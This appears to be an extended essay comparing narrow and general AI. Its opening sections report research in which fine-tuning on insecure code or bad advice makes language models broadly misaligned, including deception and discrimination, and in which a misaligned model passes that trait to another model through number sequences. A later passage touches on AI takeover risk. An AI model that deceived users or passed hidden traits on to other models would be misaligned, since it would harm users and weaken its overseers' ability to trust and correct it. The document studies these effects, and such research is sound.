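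The misalignment also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it cannot simply be the loss of that training. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers produced it too. But in one experiment, training on only 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

### How general the effect is

Later experiments confirm that training on bad advice can produce high rates of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% after training on bad medical advice, 35% after risky financial advice and 27% after dangerous sports advice. But the effect varies greatly between models, and training on insecure code is one of the less reliable ways to produce it.

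Domingues and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with eight freely available models and 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each kind of behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived users in 10% of answers before training and 55% afterwards, the shift would be 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The fine-tuning method changed only part of Qwen3.8's unusual network, which could explain its small shift.

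Control models, which the researchers trained on the same prompts with good answers, showed almost none of the shift. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that had first made insecure code famous. But it increased discrimination, with a shift of 0.18, so a developer who asked only those eight questions would have missed the change.

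The difference between the harmful data and the controls is not always as clear as it was for GPT-4o. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original data, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used real answers to chemistry questions from the website Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most popular ones, but the popular ones also caused some. Some of the broad change may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken earlier safety training.

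Zhang and colleagues chose human answers because text written by a model can carry hidden information about that model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. Training another model on those sequences could make it misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Data that looks narrow can evidently teach a model things that a person reading it would not notice.

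### Why the change spreads

Wang and colleagues think the training activates a character the model can already play. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that had become stronger. The most influential one corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four other models. They searched a million web pages for text that activates these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

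Nadaf's experiment supports this explanation but complicates it. He identified a persona-related pattern in a Qwen model before fine-tuning, then blocked it while training the model on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. But blocking the persona pattern also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the result does not give developers a way to teach a narrow behaviour without the broader misalignment.

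In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. They also identified the internal pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model worse, which would be surprising if both models had adopted the same evil character.

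The two explanations predict different behaviour from a fine-tuned model. A model that has switched character might behave badly on any subject, whereas if the spread depends on similarity to the training data, a model trained on bad medical advice should be more dangerous when people ask for financial advice than when they ask for a translation. The correlations suggest that similarity matters to some degree, but they do not rule out a persona that some prompts activate more strongly than others.

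On either view, one still has to explain why training on medical questions does not produce a model that gives bad advice only about medicine. Zhang and colleagues report earlier research by Anna Soligo and others, which found that the general change is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one and more stable. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose two internal signals affect how harmful an answer is:

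1. A "character" signal has strength 3 on every subject, and a "medicine" signal has strength 1 on medical questions and 0 elsewhere.
2. Training has to raise harmfulness on medical questions by 1. It can do this by adjusting the weight on either signal.
3. The smallest adjustment that works is 0.3 for character and 0.1 for medicine, since 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.
4. On every other subject, harmfulness then rises by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

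Nine-tenths of the change spreads to other subjects, although the training data contained only medical questions. Adjusting the medicine signal alone would also have worked, but the adjustment would have had to be about three times as large. Nothing in the data penalises the spread. If the developers added good answers on other subjects, the character weight would have to return to zero and training would have to use the medicine signal.

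Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their reinforcement learning results. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written answer, yet it was enough to make a model broadly misaligned. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by varying the learning rate during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. They tried this with only one model and one training set, so a narrower solution may still exist.

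### Models that were narrow from the start

All the models in these experiments could hold a conversation, write programs and describe villains before fine-tuning. A system trained only on protein sequences has no examples of villains to imitate and cannot write insults. Training it to design toxins might make it better at designing other toxins, but there is no reason to expect it to start recommending crimes.

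In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained models from scratch on single subjects, including chess games and written codes for molecules. In one experiment, they removed every chess game that contained a check, which is an attack on the king, and then showed the models the first check in games they had not seen. These models ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with full training. They had learned most of what makes a good reply to a check from games that contained no checks.

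Even within chess, skills spread unevenly. A player can block some checks by putting a piece between the attacker and the king, but cannot block a knight's check, because knights jump over other pieces. Marosi and Antal gave a model that had never seen a check 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks. The probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90% for new knight checks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, and rose to 89% only when the researchers trained the model on blocks.

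General progress at chess reduced the data that models needed to learn missing skills. Models trained without replies to check later learned them with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needed, or 3% to 8% counting a warm-up period without such examples. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule that was as hard as replies to check for an untrained model, so the saving was partly specific to real chess.

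These tests stay within one subject. A chess model reads and writes only moves, so it cannot answer a question about medicine. At most, its chess training could give it a head start when someone trains it on medicine. There is some evidence for such head starts. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) cites research in which an older type of network learned language better after training on music or computer code. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), researchers trained models first on synthetic programs tuned for particular puzzles, then on ordinary text. Programs tuned for two of the puzzles, Blocksworld and Sokoban, prepared the models for text as effectively as programs tuned for text did, while those tuned for two other puzzles transferred less well. In every case, the models still had to learn language from text.

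A direct test would be to train systems from scratch on one subject, make them larger and better at it, and measure how much data each needs to learn something unrelated. If that amount fell steeply as the systems improved, work on strong narrow systems would also be producing general ability, even if nobody had yet put it to use. If it stayed about the same, a developer could make a chess or protein system much stronger without bringing it closer to general intelligence.

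## How specialised systems perform in use, and what harm they can do

Systems that scientists and companies already use provide better evidence of whether limited AI is useful enough for people to do without AGI than experiments on small models, which cannot settle the question. Specialised systems perform best at predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather, but general-purpose models have overtaken them in mathematics.

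### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory often took a year or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence in minutes or hours. In 2020 its second version dominated CASP, a blind test that compares predictions with unreleased laboratory structures. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts its accuracy at almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems.

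Biologists adopted AlphaFold quickly. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, report that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used its free database, which now holds over 260 million predictions, according to Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. These are the developers' own figures. Hassabis and colleagues also cite an independent analysis in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. The tool seems to have encouraged experiments instead of replacing them, though productive laboratories may have adopted it sooner.

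General-purpose models are far behind on this task. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four leading chat models to write out the three-dimensional coordinates of proteins without using any tools. They graded the answers with the TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction:

TM = (1/*L*) Σ 1 / (1 + (*dᵢ*/*d*₀)²).

*L* is the number of amino acids, and *dᵢ* is the distance between the predicted and true positions of amino acid *i* when the two shapes are overlaid. The constant *d*₀ depends on the protein's length and is about 4.6 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for 150 amino acids. If half of the amino acids are exactly in place and the rest are off by twice *d*₀, each misplaced one contributes 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the score is 0.6.

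The chat models averaged between 0.147 and 0.224. A chain of randomly placed points scored about 0.14. Specialised programs did much better:

| System | FoldBench proteins | CASP16 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDDE, given related sequences | 0.938 | 0.872 |
| ESMFold | 0.869 | 0.762 |
| Calpha, a language model joined to a folding program | 0.808 | 0.635 |
| OpenDDE, given one sequence | 0.438 | 0.368 |

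The chat models attempted only a sample of the shorter proteins, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

OpenDDE loses more than half of its score without sequences of the same protein from other organisms, which shows how much such programs depend on data. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other across species. A program can use these paired changes to infer which parts of the protein lie close together.

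Calpha is an attempt to give a general-purpose model this ability. Liu and colleagues connected a language model with nine billion parameters to two specialised parts, one that reads protein sequences and one that produces coordinates. Connecting the specialised parts directly, without the language model, gave a slightly higher average score (0.822 on FoldBench and 0.682 on CASP16), with the clearest advantage on long proteins. The two versions were trained differently, so the language model may not be the cause of the difference in scores. But including the language model made each prediction take more computing, and training it on proteins lowered its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 77.4% to 70.3%. Liu and colleagues hope that such a model will eventually use what it has read about a protein to improve the prediction, but they have not yet shown this.

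A chat model with tools can run a folding program and read the output instead of writing coordinates itself. Exame's *Corrida entre DeepMind, Anthropic e Meta vai além dos chatbots* (2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Science, which brings together more than 60 scientific databases and tools in this way. Such an arrangement still depends on specialised systems, but it is not an alternative to general-purpose AI.

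AlphaFold has also left much of biology unsolved. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that "a whole string" of related problems remains. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. Newer specialised systems are aimed at some of these problems. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs, and Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, says its ESMFold2 has designed proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, report that the same tool produced an open atlas of proteins, which Biohub says contains 1.1 billion predicted structures.

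### Weather forecasting

Moult thinks DeepMind chose protein structure because it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. Weather forecasting has this advantage too, since tomorrow's measurements show how good today's forecast was. It also has plenty of data, because forecasters have reconstructed decades of past weather over the whole globe, and a model can learn from every day of it. The output always consists of numbers for temperature, wind and pressure at each point on a grid.

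The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into operation in February 2025. The centre says the model beats its physics-based forecasts on many measures, by up to 20%, and uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey, reports that Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes on one graphics processor. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 generates hundreds of possible outcomes in under a minute on one chip. Speed and low energy use matter because forecasters estimate probabilities by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If a storm hits a city in 30 of 200 runs, they can put the risk at about 15%.

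A chat model would be a very inefficient replacement. A temperature map on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart contains about a million numbers. At three tokens per number and 100 tokens per second, a chat model would need more than eight hours to write out one map, even if it could produce the right values.

AI weather models have outperformed physics-based simulations, which shows that forecasters do not need AGI to get much better forecasts. Nobody has seriously tried to forecast global weather with a general-purpose model, so this success provides little evidence about how well a general system could do with the same data.

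Specialised systems also work less well when they lack relevant training data. Stanford HAI notes that climate modelling lags behind weather forecasting because the climate several decades from now will be unlike anything in the training data. Progress in agriculture is hard to measure because researchers have few shared datasets. Across the sciences, the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already had good data. This limits how far researchers can extend AlphaFold's success, because many valuable problems have no archive of solved examples.

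### Mathematics

In 2024, the strongest AI results at the International Mathematical Olympiad came from specialised systems. Contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, over two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Google DeepMind gave that year's problems to AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 after people had translated them into formal languages. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It had learned much as AlphaZero did, by attempting millions of problems and training on the proofs that passed the check. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model, which suggested useful extra points and lines, with a program that deduced what followed from them.

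Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. The geometry problem took 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both were general-purpose language models that read the problems in ordinary English and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limit. However, Google had prepared Gemini with extra training in mathematical reasoning and some advice on olympiad problems.

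The general models have since gone well beyond school competitions. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set. Stanford HAI still judged famous open problems to be well beyond AI in its 2026 report, but that judgement may already be out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* also reports OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

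Mathematics has a very clear measure of success, but that alone does not put specialised systems ahead of general models. General models can also train on checked answers. They start with an enormous amount of mathematical writing, whereas people have translated only a small part of mathematics into the formal proof language Lean. A hard problem may also need an idea from a distant field, and broad training is more likely to have covered it.

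Both specialised systems contained language models, so they were less separate from general AI than their names suggest. General models also now rely on Lean, a very narrow program, to confirm that their proofs are correct. A mathematician who receives 700 machine-written manuscripts has good reason to prefer those Lean has checked.

### Is the best system now always a general one?

Michaud and colleagues opened their 2025 paper on narrow AI by claiming that the most competent AI systems in any domain are general. The claim still holds for their examples, mathematics and programming, but it is too strong for protein folding, weather forecasting, chess, Go and self-driving cars.

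Specialised language models can do worse than general-purpose ones even in their own field. *LiveProteinBench* (Rong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with about 1,800 multiple-choice questions about proteins, such as which reaction a protein speeds up or where in the cell it belongs. It used only proteins added to public databases after the start of 2025, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The best general-purpose models beat models specialised in proteins by over 20 percentage points, and no specialised model averaged more than 32%. This was partly because the specialised models often failed to give a valid answer. They were also much smaller than the best general-purpose models, though general-purpose models of similar size often beat them too.

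The folding programs were not in this comparison because they produce shapes and cannot answer questions. General-purpose models seem to be ahead on tasks like answering questions about a protein's function, where a model can draw on what biologists have written about similar proteins and reason through the options in words. Specialised models seem to be ahead on tasks like predicting a protein's shape, which requires turning a sequence into thousands of precise coordinates.

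Specialised systems also vary in how narrow they are. Stanford HAI describes GPN-Star, a DNA model with 200 million parameters that outperformed one with 40 billion. Both models specialise in genomes, so the result suggests that good design can matter more than size, not that narrow AI is better than general AI. In physics, a model trained on many kinds of simulation did up to 29 times better than models built for particular kinds. The broader training helped, but it was all within physics, and the model cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

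Specialised systems could provide much of what people hope AGI will do for science, at least in fields with good data. They are a poorer substitute in work that consists of reading, writing and deciding what to do next. A drug company can use one program to predict a protein's shape and another to propose molecules that bind to it, but without AGI it would still have to pay people to choose which disease to treat, notice when two experiments contradict each other and persuade a regulator.

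Even AGI would not remove every delay. Stanford HAI observes that AI can propose drug candidates much faster than anyone can test them, because clinical trials take years. A company that already has a hundred promising molecules but money for only three trials gains little from a system that proposes a thousand.

### Building costs and running costs

A specialised system is usually cheap to run but expensive to build. Its developers need labelled data and engineers who know the subject, and they have to start again for each new task. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) points out that applying a general-purpose model to a new task takes little more than writing a prompt. The general model's developer recovers the enormous cost of training from all its customers.

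The choice depends on how often someone will use the system. Let *B* be the cost of building a specialist and *s* the cost of each use. Let *A* be the cost of adapting and testing a general model for the same task, and *g* the cost of each use. If both do the job equally well, the specialist is cheaper when the number of uses, *n*, satisfies

*n* > (*B* − *A*) / (*g* − *s*).

Suppose a specialised system costs $200,000 to build and a tenth of a cent per use, while a general model costs $2,000 to set up and five cents per use. The specialised system becomes cheaper overall after about four million uses. Building one therefore makes sense for a parcel company that reads millions of labels a day, but not for a hospital that translates 20,000 letters a year.

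These figures are invented, but they illustrate why general-purpose models can dominate even where specialists are more efficient. Most organisations have many small tasks and few enormous ones. Coding agents may change this by making specialists cheaper to build. If *B* fell to $20,000, the hospital would still be better off with the general model, but many medium-sized users would switch to specialists. Those specialists would depend on general-purpose AI to build them, so they would not help anyone who wants to do without it.

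*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for a prize on the future of AI, predicts that narrow systems will be more cost-effective than AGI. It argues that, with equal data and computing power, 1,000 separate narrow networks would outperform a single AGI at any real business or military objective, so nobody would bother with AGI once its feasibility was clear. The essay offers no data to support this. The prediction looks reasonable for a task like weather forecasting, but Ngo's objection to Drexler applies here too, since developers would have to train each of the 1,000 networks separately in any ability they all need, such as understanding English.

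The author also expects narrow networks with frozen weights to pose no risk of attempting a takeover, because a network that forms no memories cannot follow a multi-step plan. This is mistaken, because today's agents also have frozen weights but keep track of long tasks in text that they write and read back.

### Why bounded tasks are easier to check

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue that narrow tools are safer partly because developers have to define the task, inspect the data and measure the errors before they have a working tool. They say someone using a general-purpose model can skip these steps. Their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed and contains no new measurements.

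Suppose a police force uses a face-matching system that wrongly flags one in 1,000 people who are not on its watch list. If the force scans 50,000 such people at a football match, it can expect about 50 false alarms and assign enough officers to check them. It can also calculate the error rate by sex or ethnic group and test which parts of an image most affect the result. An officer who receives an alert compares two faces and decides whether to stop the person, so it is clear what the machine contributed and who is responsible.

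If the force uses a general-purpose model to summarise witness statements, there is no comparable error rate, because many different summaries of one statement are acceptable. A summary may get every fact right but leave out that the witness was not wearing her glasses. The model can generate an explanation for its choice of details, but that explanation may have little to do with how it produced the summary. An officer can check the summary only by reading the statement, which is the work the force wanted to avoid.

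Relins and Birks classify a product as narrow or general-purpose by its underlying model, so a product that only summarises statements still counts as general-purpose AI if it runs on a general model. They recommend that police forces choose a narrow tool wherever one is feasible, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them in police work. They accept that a narrow tool will often be too expensive to build, or impossible because there is too little data.

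Much of the advantage, however, comes from the bounded output rather than the narrow model. The force could ask a general-purpose model only whether each crime report mentions a weapon, then compare its answers with those of officers on 1,000 reports. The resulting error rate would be as meaningful as the face matcher's, but it would apply only to that version of the model, which the supplier might replace next month. The model would also keep all its other abilities, which matters if someone connects it to other systems or hides instructions in a report.

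### Harm from narrow systems

A known error rate does not make a tool fair. Relins and Birks draw on work by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), who analysed programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Suppose such a program has two properties in every group of people: 60% of those it flags go on to reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who will. Now apply it to two groups of 1,000 people with different rates of reoffending:

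| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged correctly | 300 | 120 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged wrongly | 200 (40%) | 80 (10%) |

People flagged by the program are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B. No adjustment can make all of these rates equal while the program makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates. Measuring the rates reveals this conflict, but people still have to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

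The measure may also be the wrong one. Police do not know where all crimes happen, so programs that predict crime learn from records of arrests and reported offences. If two districts have the same amount of crime, the one with twice as many patrols will probably have more arrests. The program then recommends more patrols there, which lead to more arrests, and the next version learns from those. The program could predict arrests very accurately throughout. AlphaFold's developers did not have this problem, because a laboratory can determine a protein's shape independently of the prediction.

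Narrow systems that act in the physical world can cause physical harm. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. US investigators found that its software did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Although the car's task was bounded, its designers had not planned for everything it could meet on the street.

Other narrow systems are dangerous because they work well. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported in 2022 that software for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, some of them known chemical weapons. They ran the experiment only on a computer, to warn their field, and made none of the substances. The software had no goals of its own and no general intelligence, but its predictions of how molecules affect the body were useful for designing both medicines and poisons.

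Biological design tools, which propose new proteins or stretches of DNA, raise the same concern. Designing a protein that binds to a target in the body can help cure a disease, but it might also help someone cause one. A design is still far from a working weapon, because making and testing it takes skill, materials and time. A tool's scores on scientific tests do not show how much it would help a malicious user.

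Restricting access is also harder for these tools than for chatbots. According to Stanford HAI, most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, and many of their developers publish them in full. A company can refuse dangerous requests to its chatbot, but developers cannot supervise a model that people run on their own computers. The training data for Evo 2, a large open model of DNA, excludes viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, but further training could restore some of what its developers removed.

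General-purpose AI could make narrow tools more dangerous. Many scientific programs are hard to operate, which keeps people without training from using them. A chat model that can run these programs on request makes them easier for both students and criminals to use.

A rule that banned AGI but exempted every narrow system would therefore leave some serious risks in place. It would address the fear that an AI might escape human control, since a program that proposes molecules cannot make plans or deceive its users. But people could still misuse such a program, and the safeguards needed depend on its subject. A program that designs toxins, unlike a translation program, needs checks on who may use it.

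### What specialists might have become

The performance of specialised systems now in use does not show what such systems would have achieved with the money and talent that went to general-purpose models. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* relays a Financial Times report that most of AlphaFold's original researchers have moved to other work, including projects based on Gemini, and that almost a quarter have left the company. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, worked on Google's coding models before he announced his move to Anthropic. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of science, said that the laboratory had spent nine years organising projects around concrete goals and that "the strategy has evolved".

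The break-up is weak evidence that specialised AI has reached its limits. Randolph reports that the team had largely achieved its goals, and that researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended its work. Companies may also prefer general-purpose models because they can sell them to more customers, regardless of which approach would produce better science for the same money.

In mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems within a year, but their resources were unequal. We do not know what a successor to AlphaProof would have achieved with the computing power that went into Gemini. It might have kept AlphaProof's lead, or it might have run short of formal problems to learn from.

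Specialised systems have also benefited from work on general-purpose ones. Protein models use the transformer and other methods from language research, and demand for chatbots has funded much of the recent progress in AI chips. If investors had put the same money into specialised systems alone, there might now be better programs for enzymes, crops and climate. But if they had avoided general-purpose models and invested less overall, some of today's specialised systems would probably be worse.

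## Measurements of AI's part in developing AI

Specialised systems have also helped to build general-purpose ones. Google trains its Gemini models on chips of its own design, and a narrow system called AlphaChip helps to lay them out. AlphaChip treats layout as a game in which it places the large components one at a time, with a reward that depends on how long the wires are and how crowded the chip is. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip on three generations of these chips, and that AlphaChip's layouts for the newest needed about 6% less wire than those of human experts. Other chip designers dispute how well the method compares with existing commercial software. Even if Google DeepMind is right, AlphaChip makes computing somewhat cheaper or faster without becoming any more general.

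AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs, including some that the company uses to train AI. It works in a cycle:

1. Engineers supply a program to improve and a second program that scores each version.
2. Gemini models suggest changes.
3. The scoring program tests the changed versions.
4. AlphaEvolve keeps the promising ones and gives them to Gemini as material for the next round.

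Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel (a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip) by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because the kernel accounts for only about a twentieth of the training time. Halving Gemini's training time would take about 70 successive savings of 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to the computers in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

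AlphaEvolve works on narrow problems, but it runs on a general-purpose model, and one of its solutions sped up the training of that model's successors. A ban on general-purpose models would therefore have ruled out AlphaEvolve but not AlphaChip. People chose the problems for both systems and decided what counted as an improvement.

### What the laboratories count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish broader figures on how much of their own work AI does. Each figure has its own definition, and each company measured itself.

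| Figure | What it counts | How the company measured it | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% of merged code (Anthropic, May 2026) | Code by Claude that became part of the company's shared software | Its own records | Decide what the code is for |
| 26% of AI research "led" by Claude (Anthropic, August 2026; under 1% in February) | Work in which Claude takes the lead | Ratings made with its own models | Supervise the work |
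| "Automated research intern" (OpenAI, September 2026) | Well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Its own tests | Set priorities and direct the work |

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much it speeds up development. If Claude writes 80% of a program in a minute but an engineer needs a day to decide what the program should do and another to find the mistakes, the company has saved only the time an engineer would have spent typing. The figure for research led by Claude is a better measure, but it depends on how raters distinguish leading a project from assisting with one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI still needed human intervention. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up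 its own development?* reports that OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can work out how to solve a loosely described engineering problem, and it can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse at choosing goals, including deciding which experiments are worth running.

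An outside test showed a similar gap. According to Salvaggio, researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, and the human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not make good use of feedback or start again when an approach had clearly failed. The test covered only two research projects, too few to show how often agents fail this way.

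### From more code to faster progress

Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so research output may not have risen as much. METR researcher Kwa (2026) nevertheless concluded from the increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done.

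A simple economic model shows how such a conclusion could follow. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, and code contributes a third of the value. If code increases eightfold and everything else stays the same, output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). This estimate holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Agents can easily produce long programs that nobody would have thought worth writing by hand, and each one adds to the measured amount of code. Kwa says the conclusion is his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

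Even a true doubling of each researcher's output would not double the pace of AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, estimated that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Amdahl's law applies here too. If engineering took up 40 of every 100 days needed for progress, making it 1.6 times as fast would cut the total to 85 days, so progress would be about 18% faster. The other 60 days might be spent waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

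### Why self-reports are weak evidence

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps. Anthropic did so for its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. As METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 did so well on the company's tests that they were no longer informative.

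In May 2026, METR criticized the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's more important objection was that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

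A larger survey still needs a definition of "helps." In a survey published in May, METR (2026) distinguished speed (how much less time a task takes) from value (how much more useful work gets done). For example, a researcher may use AI to draw 20 charts in an hour that would take 20 hours by hand, a twentyfold increase in speed. But if she needed only two charts, and would have drawn just those by hand in two hours, AI has saved her one hour.

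Experiments avoid some of these problems. In 2025, METR randomly assigned experienced programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and repeating the experiment has become difficult. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the ones AI would have helped with most, the experiment would underestimate the benefit. Some programmers also chose different kinds of task because they had AI, or did work of a different quality with it.

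### When a feedback loop sustains itself

Faster research can cause an intelligence explosion only if enough of the improvement feeds back into further research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents this process as a network of influences. Each influence has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. The acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

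The simplest case has one loop with two steps. A 1% improvement in AI raises research output by *a* percent, and a 1% increase in research output improves AI by *b* percent. An initial 1% improvement in AI then leads to a further improvement of *ab* percent, which leads to another of (*ab*)² percent, and so on. The process sustains itself only if *ab* is at least 1, and it accelerates if *ab* is greater than 1.

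| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on research, *a* | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Effect of research on AI, *b* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Strength of the loop, *ab* | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Successive gains, starting from 1% | 1%, 0.4%, 0.16%, 0.06%… | 1%, 1.2%, 1.44%, 1.73%… |
| Total | About 1.67% | No limit |

In the first column, AI helps to improve AI, but the gains shrink toward zero, so a laboratory needs new chips, new data or human ideas to keep progressing. In the second column, each round produces more than the last until something changes the elasticities. For example, if good ideas become harder to find, *b* falls, and the loop can drop back below the threshold.

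AI can feed back into its own development through several loops, because better models can write research code, help design chips and earn money that buys more computing. In this simplified model, the strengths of loops that pass through the same capability add up, so a software loop of 0.7 and a chip loop of 0.4 would together exceed the threshold for an explosion, even though neither would alone. A narrow system such as AlphaChip could therefore contribute to an explosion that it could not start by itself.

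Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated from existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. The calculation dates from September 2026 and depends on elasticities that are hard to measure from outside the companies. The paper lists quantities the companies could measure and publish.

AI might improve narrowly, becoming better at the tests used in AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work. A laboratory could then see rapid progress on its own measures while a hospital or law firm using its models noticed little change.

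### Did progress at Anthropic double?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. On 5 November, METR published the most thorough outside assessment so far and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their former rate.

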